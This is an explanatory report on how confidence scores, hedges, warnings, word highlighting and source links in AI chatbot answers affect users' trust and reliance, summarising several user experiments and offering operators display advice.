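How users read a confidence score affects how much of the answer they accept. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains ten statements and is marked "85%". A user who takes this as the share of the text that is correct may expect one or two small mistakes and accept the rest, while a user who takes it as proof that the answer was checked may accept everything. A recalibrated score for the whole answer means the chance that the answer is right, so both users have misread it.

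Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some objected that a number was vague unless the system explained where it came from. Several wanted to use the signal to decide how much checking to do. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong answer much worse. One participant said that seeing high confidence in a wrong answer would probably make him stop using AI.

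Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health, compared with 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer, less common than searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Since people apparently want to know about low confidence but rarely ask, a useful warning probably has to appear automatically.

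### A large experiment with small effects

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a confidence phrase in the text.

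People rated the accuracy of answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, which is still above the midpoint. The gap of 0.15 is statistically significant but is less than 4% of the scale's range. It didn't differ significantly between the types of confidence display.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones without help. Across all the displays, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could have learned a lot from a reliable signal.

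But the researchers in this experiment assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The results therefore show how much a confidence display changes people's impressions, not whether an informative one improves their decisions. Participants also had no decision to make, since they only rated a single screenshot. Someone about to take a medicine or send a payment might look more carefully.

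Labels got the highest trust ratings and percentages the lowest, but this difference was also small (about 0.13 standard deviations). Higher trust isn't a reason to prefer labels, because many of the answers were wrong and a display that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike does no good. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, its correctness affected trust by 1.9 standard deviations, and the type of display no longer had a significant effect.

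### Labels that match the advice and labels that don't

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, measured people's decisions rather than their impressions. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion presented as AI advice and could change their answer. The suggestions were scripted so that ten were right and ten wrong. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

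Each suggestion came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles, the statement matched the advice: right suggestions were labelled highly confident and wrong ones slightly confident. On seven puzzles, these labels were reversed, and the other five suggestions were labelled moderately confident.

| Measure | Matching label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
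| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite a right suggestion | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Perceived usefulness (out of 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The third and fourth rows show the ratio of times people made each mistake to times they avoided it, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common. When a correct suggestion had a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. The measure of appropriate reliance is broader than usual because it also counts cases where people had the same answer as the system and rightly became more or less confident in it.

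The 20-point gain comes from matching labels that were right every time, which no real signal is guaranteed to be. Fregosi and colleagues call these labels "calibrated", but that word usually means that 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct, so one in five would still be wrong.

Every participant also saw both kinds of label in the same session. The label was misleading on almost half of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, so people had little reason to follow it, but they still did. The experiment shows that confidence labels can strongly affect how much people rely on the system, which helps or harms accuracy depending on the label.

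The matching and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. Also, no group saw suggestions without labels, so we can't tell whether matching labels were better than no labels.

### Should the operator shade the score?

Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence displays may be better when people are seeking information, because trust fell most when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. Caution protects the system's reputation, but Fregosi and colleagues' results show that it can have drawbacks. If an operator displays 60% for answers that are right 80% of the time, some users will reject correct answers or waste time checking them.

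According to Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that overstating a system's confidence could sometimes improve people's accuracy. This can happen when people ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. In the logic puzzles, for example, people would have got 50% of the answers right by accepting every suggestion, about twice what people in the pilot achieved alone.

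But accepting everything would also mean accepting all ten wrong suggestions, and exaggerated scores make these harder to find. They also mislead users who use the number to weigh their own risks. An operator who wants users to be more cautious with medical answers can keep the true score and raise the threshold below which it asks them to check the answer.

### Hedged wording

A model's answer can also include a hedge, as in "I'm not sure, but the museum probably closes at six." *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2024), an experiment summarized by Warren and colleagues, found that such hedges affected users' trust and reliance. The effects depended heavily on the exact phrase, so an operator who rewrites a tested hedge needs to test the new wording.

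Readers also differ widely in how they understand phrases such as "very confident", according to several studies cited by Warren and colleagues, including *What large language models know and what people think they know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025). A phrase can therefore give users the wrong idea of the system's confidence, even if the score behind it is accurate.

An operator can measure this gap by asking users how likely they think an answer is to be right. If "probably" appears only beside answers with a recalibrated score of 80%, but users estimate a 92% chance on average that those answers are right, the word makes users overconfident by 12 points. The operator should also check how much users' estimates vary, because an average of 80% could come from some users who believe 60% and others who believe 100%.

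Hedges can also make claims that the signal doesn't support. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the high-confidence version of the plant answer began with "Plant experts agree" and the low-confidence version warned that few sources gave the same instructions. A score based on token probabilities or repeated answers provides no evidence about what experts or sources agree on, so "Experts agree" would add a factual claim that may be false.

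People who saw such phrases along with source icons gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer. Their ratings were 0.14 standard deviations higher than those of people who saw the confidence bubble, the only difference reported as significant. No group saw the phrases alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wording contributed. The ratings also don't measure whether people judged the answer correctly.

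### What general warnings change

Many chatbots display a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" with every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better for people seeking health information. The study divided 500 participants into five groups. One group saw only a general disclaimer. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models. These cards covered the risks either in general or for health questions, with or without an explanation of their causes. All participants then viewed five prepared health conversations with a chatbot.

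The detailed warnings reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But overall, the detailed warnings didn't make participants more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who knew more about AI became more confident, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less became less confident. The AI knowledge test had only two questions, so it separates people only roughly.

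People can be confident in their own judgement and still judge badly. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, people who knew less about language models trusted them more and felt more confident about when to rely on them. Some of those people may have been overconfident, and it would be an improvement if they felt less sure. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether participants accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They also had no group without a disclaimer, so the study can't show whether the usual short warning has any effect.

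Warnings shifted people's preferences between chatbots and ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but participants still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. A general warning may therefore help people decide what kinds of questions to ask a chatbot, but it can't help them decide which answers to check, because every answer carries the same warning.

The earlier example of 100 answers, 70 of them right, shows the difference. Suppose users accept a random 90% of the answers without a warning and a random 60% with one. A check costs 2 and an accepted error costs 20, and checking always finds the right answer. The last row assumes that users see Signal B's recalibrated scores and check only the answers marked 44%.

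| Display | Answers checked | Right answers checked needlessly | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 27 | 560 |
| General warning | 40 | 28 | 18 | 440 |
| Signal B | 50 | 22 | 2 | 140 |

The acceptance rates are invented. At these rates, the warning saves money because errors cost much more than checks, even though users are no better at finding the errors. If a check cost 10 instead, the warning would raise the total cost from 640 to 760. With Signal B, users check only a few more answers than with the general warning but accept far fewer wrong ones.

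### Numbers, labels or phrases

The best argument for showing a number is that users can apply their own threshold. An 80% chance of being right may be enough for choosing a restaurant but not for taking a medicine, and the operator often doesn't know what the user will do with the answer. A label such as "high confidence" hides the probability the user needs to make this decision.

Numbers can also suggest more precision than the operator has. If 40 out of 50 checked answers at a certain score were right, the 95% interval for accuracy at that score runs from about 66% to 90%, so "about 8 in 10" describes the evidence better than "80.3%".

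Labels are quicker to read, and Fregosi and colleagues chose them partly because people interpret percentages differently. They point out that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Labels have the same problem, because a user who sees "high" can't tell which definition the operator chose. If "high" starts at 80%, up to one in five answers at the bottom of that range will be wrong. Given the costs above, such an answer is worth checking, but the label would discourage users from checking it.

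A label works better when it gives an instruction. "Check before paying" is clearer than "medium confidence", and the operator can set the threshold for showing it based on the costs of a payment. The operator has to know the task to do this, so such labels are safer in a company's invoice assistant than in a general chatbot, where users could rely on the same answer for a quiz or a lawsuit.

Phrases fit naturally into conversation, and a voice assistant can read them aloud, but they have the least consistent meaning. An operator can reduce this problem by including the number, as in "About 8 in 10 answers like this are right."

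None of these experiments shows which format is best. Warren and colleagues compared the formats using uninformative signals and didn't ask participants to make decisions, while Fregosi and colleagues tested decisions with only one format. For a general-purpose service with a recalibrated score, a rounded frequency with a short explanation seems the safest starting point, because it rules out more misreadings than a percentage or label alone.

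### Showing a signal only when action is needed

The operator can show a message only when the user should do something, rather than a score beside every answer. This fits how Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to use confidence, which was to decide how much to check. It also keeps messages off answers where a mistake hardly matters, and users may be less likely to ignore a message they rarely see.

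Users may take the lack of a message as a sign that the answer is safe. The experiments on film questions suggest that many people will accept an unmarked answer even when it is wrong. An operator should leave answers unmarked only if tests show that their error rate is acceptable without a check. In the example with Signal B, the unmarked answers would be wrong 4% of the time. If that is too high for medicine doses, every dose needs a check, whatever its score.

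Messages also lose their value if they appear too often, because users who repeatedly check right answers may start to ignore them. With Signal B, half of all answers would carry a message, and 22 of the 50 marked answers would be right. The operator can track how often users follow the messages and, if that rate falls, look for a signal with better ranking ability. Making messages rarer by accepting a higher error rate among unmarked answers would defeat their purpose.

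A system that is accurate enough can reasonably show no confidence signal for low-stakes questions. When the stakes are high, prompting the user to check a specific fact is probably more useful than always showing a score. But these studies didn't compare a permanent display with one that appears only when needed, so an operator should test both on real users.

### Two wordings for the same 80%

Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that the deadline for returning a coat is 14 June. The recalibrated score is 80%, based on past answers to similar questions. A sound message would be:

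> About 8 in 10 answers with this score were right when we checked them. Nobody has checked this one, so it's worth confirming the return deadline before you rely on it.

The first sentence explains that the number is how often whole answers are correct, not how much of this answer is correct. The second keeps the customer from assuming that someone has already checked the answer. The third gives the customer a next step, ideally with a link to the order page. The operator has to update the message whenever the mapping changes.

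A misleading message would be:

> Checked for accuracy: 80% confidence.

The message uses the same number, but the customer may think that someone checked the 14 June deadline, or that 80% of the answer's details are correct. "Checked" refers to the past cases, but the customer can't know that. The message also doesn't suggest looking up the deadline, although the answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

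Even the sound message needs testing. The operator can show it to a few dozen people and ask, "Out of 100 answers with this message, how many would you expect to be wrong?" and "Has anyone checked this answer?" The correct replies are "about 20" and "no." If many people get these wrong, the operator needs to change the wording before testing its effect on decisions.

The next test should use real answers and the scores the system gave them, and randomly show some users the answer with the message and others the answer alone. The operator can then count how often each group accepts right answers and checks wrong ones. Trust ratings can help explain the results but can't replace these counts.

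If users accept 80% of wrong answers without the message and 60% with it, such a test needs about 80 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one answer in five is wrong, each group needs about 400 answers in total, and more if each person judges several.

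## Show which part of an answer is uncertain

A long answer can be right about most things and wrong about the one detail the user needs. Suppose an assistant gives a traveller a departure time, a platform and a fare. The model is sure of the time and platform, but the fare has a 60% chance of being right. A score of 60% for the whole answer would be accurate, because the answer is right only if all three details are. But a traveller who only wants the departure time couldn't tell from the score that the time is more reliable than the fare. Some users would also take the score to mean that 60% of the details are correct, a misreading that Warren and colleagues heard in their interviews.

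### Ways to mark part of an answer

The method that takes the least computation is to shade each word by its token probability, with less likely words shaded darker. Token probability depends on wording as well as fact, so an unusual adjective can be darker than a doubtful date.

Software can also split the answer into claims or reasoning steps and ask the model how confident it is in each one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited 100 claims from biographies, of which 83 were supported, five were false and 12 couldn't be decided. The model's stated confidence averaged 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the false ones. The scores ranked the claims well (AUROC 0.884), but a user who saw 83% beside a false claim would probably accept it. These figures are rough because only five claims were false, but they suggest marking the lowest-scoring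 claims instead of printing every raw score.

A third method marks the places where repeated answers differ. *DECK* (2026), which sorts model errors by consistency and confidence, proposes scoring each claim by the share of sampled answers that contain or imply it. Claims are hard to match when answers word or order them differently. The paper tested its sorting scheme only on short answers.

The last option is to put a link to a source beside the claim. The link lets the user check the claim for errors, but it doesn't show how likely an error is.

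### Three displays for medical answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three of these levels of detail. They gave 192 people in the United States, mostly graduates and none with a medical job, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

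Three groups of 48 people each saw a different uncertainty display, and a fourth group of 48 saw none. The first display was a bar with one score for the whole answer. The second was a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third shaded uncertain words in red, and users could hide the fainter shading with a slider.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
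|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62, where 1 means no difference). Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Agreement may have risen because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability and stay unshaded, which may look like approval. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise.

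Step scores reduced checking: people who saw them opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people with no display (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI's response (74.3% against 67.5%, odds ratio 1.87), but their confidence in their own answers was 0.40 standard deviations lower. The single score lowered confidence by 0.23 standard deviations without significantly changing how much people checked.

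The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports an overall click rate of 31.8% for one group, but elsewhere gives the same group rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%.

Checking less may be harmless if people skip only the checks they don't need. The group with step scores searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group with no display searched at similar rates on both, with no significant difference. The two groups also accepted wrong answers about equally often. But the questions were so hard that checking often failed to reveal the error, and one participant who reported checking carefully got only half of them right. Skipping checks could do more harm on questions that a quick search would settle.

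None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't rule out a gain or loss of a few points.

The study's results also don't separate the effect of each format from the effect of the signal behind it, because each format used a different signal. The shading used token probabilities, the bar used the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, and the diagram used its stated confidence in each argument, adjusted by a further calculation. The researchers argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and display. They also left the scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems might show. The shading may therefore have failed because people misread coloured words, or because the colours were on the wrong words. To find out which, an operator could show one group the average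 of a set of claim scores and another group the same scores beside each claim.

### Marks that predict what the user will change

An earlier experiment compared two signals in the same format. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex, a model from the early 2020s. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. One task had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one highlighted the tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

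To find the likely edits, the researchers had first asked six other people to correct each piece of code, then highlighted every token that at least four changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 203 characters for likely edits and 205 for low probability.

| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
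| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed by the final code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the code likely to need editing was highlighted than when low-probability tokens were highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant, and the differences in tests passed weren't significant. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because many programmers ran out of time.

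One task shows why the two signals differed. Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 added an unwanted "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that zero. The low-probability method highlighted words such as "class", "if" and "return", where Codex could have written something else but the programmer had nothing to fix.

Programmers left 35.3% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged when these were highlighted, compared with 53.5% when they weren't. Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference (73.9% unchanged with highlights, 76.8% without), so programmers weren't simply changing whatever was highlighted. This suggests that a useful highlight predicts what the user will want to do next.

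This was a best case, because the predictions came from people who had corrected the same code. An operator would have to predict edits to new answers from past ones. For example, an insurer whose staff correct drafted letters could use the saved corrections to learn which kinds of detail they usually change. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, a model trained on edits can't learn about mistakes that people never notice. It would also learn from edits that only change style. The operator would still need independently checked answers to find the errors that staff miss.

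Highlights can't mark what an answer leaves out. The base 7 code also failed to handle one special case, and some programmers in every group submitted it without fixing the omission. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. The researchers suggest margin notes for likely omissions. A written answer could include a note such as "This answer may not cover doses for children."

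In interviews afterwards, the programmers preferred shading to exact percentages and wanted few highlights. They disliked a single score for all the code because they would still have to find the bug. Some suggested marking a line or a block that does one job, which is roughly like marking a claim in prose.

### When caution leads people to reject correct answers

Highlighting possibly false content can make readers more cautious, according to a finding cited in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026). *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a lab study in which confidence highlighting helped users catch errors.

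But highlighting uncertain words may also make people more cautious about correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such highlights on law school admission test questions and numerical estimates. On the estimates, fewer people adopted the AI's number outright when they saw highlights. A general disclaimer had the same effect, which suggests that part of the change was general caution. The paper warns that results from one task may not carry over to another.

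According to *PaperTrail*, experiments found that word-level uncertainty cues reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down without reliably improving appropriate reliance. If people accept fewer wrong answers without improving overall, they are probably also rejecting more right ones.

False claims are often rare, which makes this problem worse. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, six of them false, and the software marks five of the false claims and ten of the true ones. This is a good result, since most of the errors are marked and 85 claims are left alone, but two-thirds of the marked claims are true. A reader who deletes everything marked loses ten true claims to remove five false ones. Looking up the 15 claims takes only time, so "Check this date" is a better label than "Possibly false".

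Marks also help only if people read the answer where the marks appear. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading. If a user pastes a paragraph into an email, the marks may disappear, so an operator could add the warning to the copied text.

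### Links that users open and links they don't

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether source links help people judge an answer. The 308 participants received hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with prepared responses from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each response came with three links, an explanation, both or neither.

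When a response had no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Links therefore improved appropriate reliance, which none of the displays in the medical study did. Links had smaller effects when the response also had an explanation, and explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

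Most participants ignored the links. Of the 308, 189 never opened one, and only 45 opened at least one on every question that had them. The table shows how accurate people's final answers were:

| Links | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to open the links, so part of the difference may be because those who opened them were more careful. Even after opening a link, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

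Unopened links still made answers look better supported. When the AI was wrong, people who didn't open the links rated its justification 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with about 4.2 for people who saw no links and 4.08 for people who opened them. Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. But people who didn't open the links didn't accept wrong answers more often than people who saw no links.

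Some people found errors without opening anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory responses and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Since only three questions had contradictions, differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest having software highlight contradictions, which users could then check on the spot.

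Chatbots may rarely give users a link in everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed records of real chatbot conversations, most of them with ChatGPT and none later than October 2025. In 368,644 exchanges where the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbot's answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time in a small check. At that rate, there would still be about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. The true share of answers with links may be higher, because the saved records had lost some sources.

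Users questioned answers more often when they included links. Relative to simply carrying on, asking the chatbot for support or confirmation was 1.73 times as likely after an answer with a web address, and disputing the answer was 1.86 times as likely. The ratios for hedged wording were only 1.10 and 1.04. Links may not cause the questioning, since sceptical users may be more likely to ask for sources in the first place. The records don't include clicks, so Biswas and Lin can't tell how people treated the links they left unopened.

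A phrase such as "according to the official notice" makes a claim sound more credible without giving the user anything to check. An operator can require a link to the notice whenever the model uses such a phrase, and remove the phrase if the system can't find one.

### Evidence to check or a score to trust

Users can't verify a confidence score from the score alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that displaying scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers with similar scores were correct. A link to the relevant passage can show them which answers are correct.

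Links have their own weaknesses. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a model may link to a real source but misrepresent its contents. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and mostly accurate, and broken or irrelevant ones would probably help less. Checking links also takes time. People who opened them spent an average of 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

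The score and the link work well together if the score determines which claims are marked and the link lets the user check them. In the example with 100 claims, at one minute per claim, looking up only the 15 marked claims would take 15 minutes instead of 100, but would miss one false claim.

For the traveller, the display could leave the departure time and platform unmarked, with a link to the timetable, and put a "Check the fare before you travel" link beside the fare. That link should open the page with that fare on it, so that the traveller doesn't have to search for it from the railway's home page. For a claim with no source to consult, such as a forecast of next month's fares, a recalibrated score may be the best the operator can offer.
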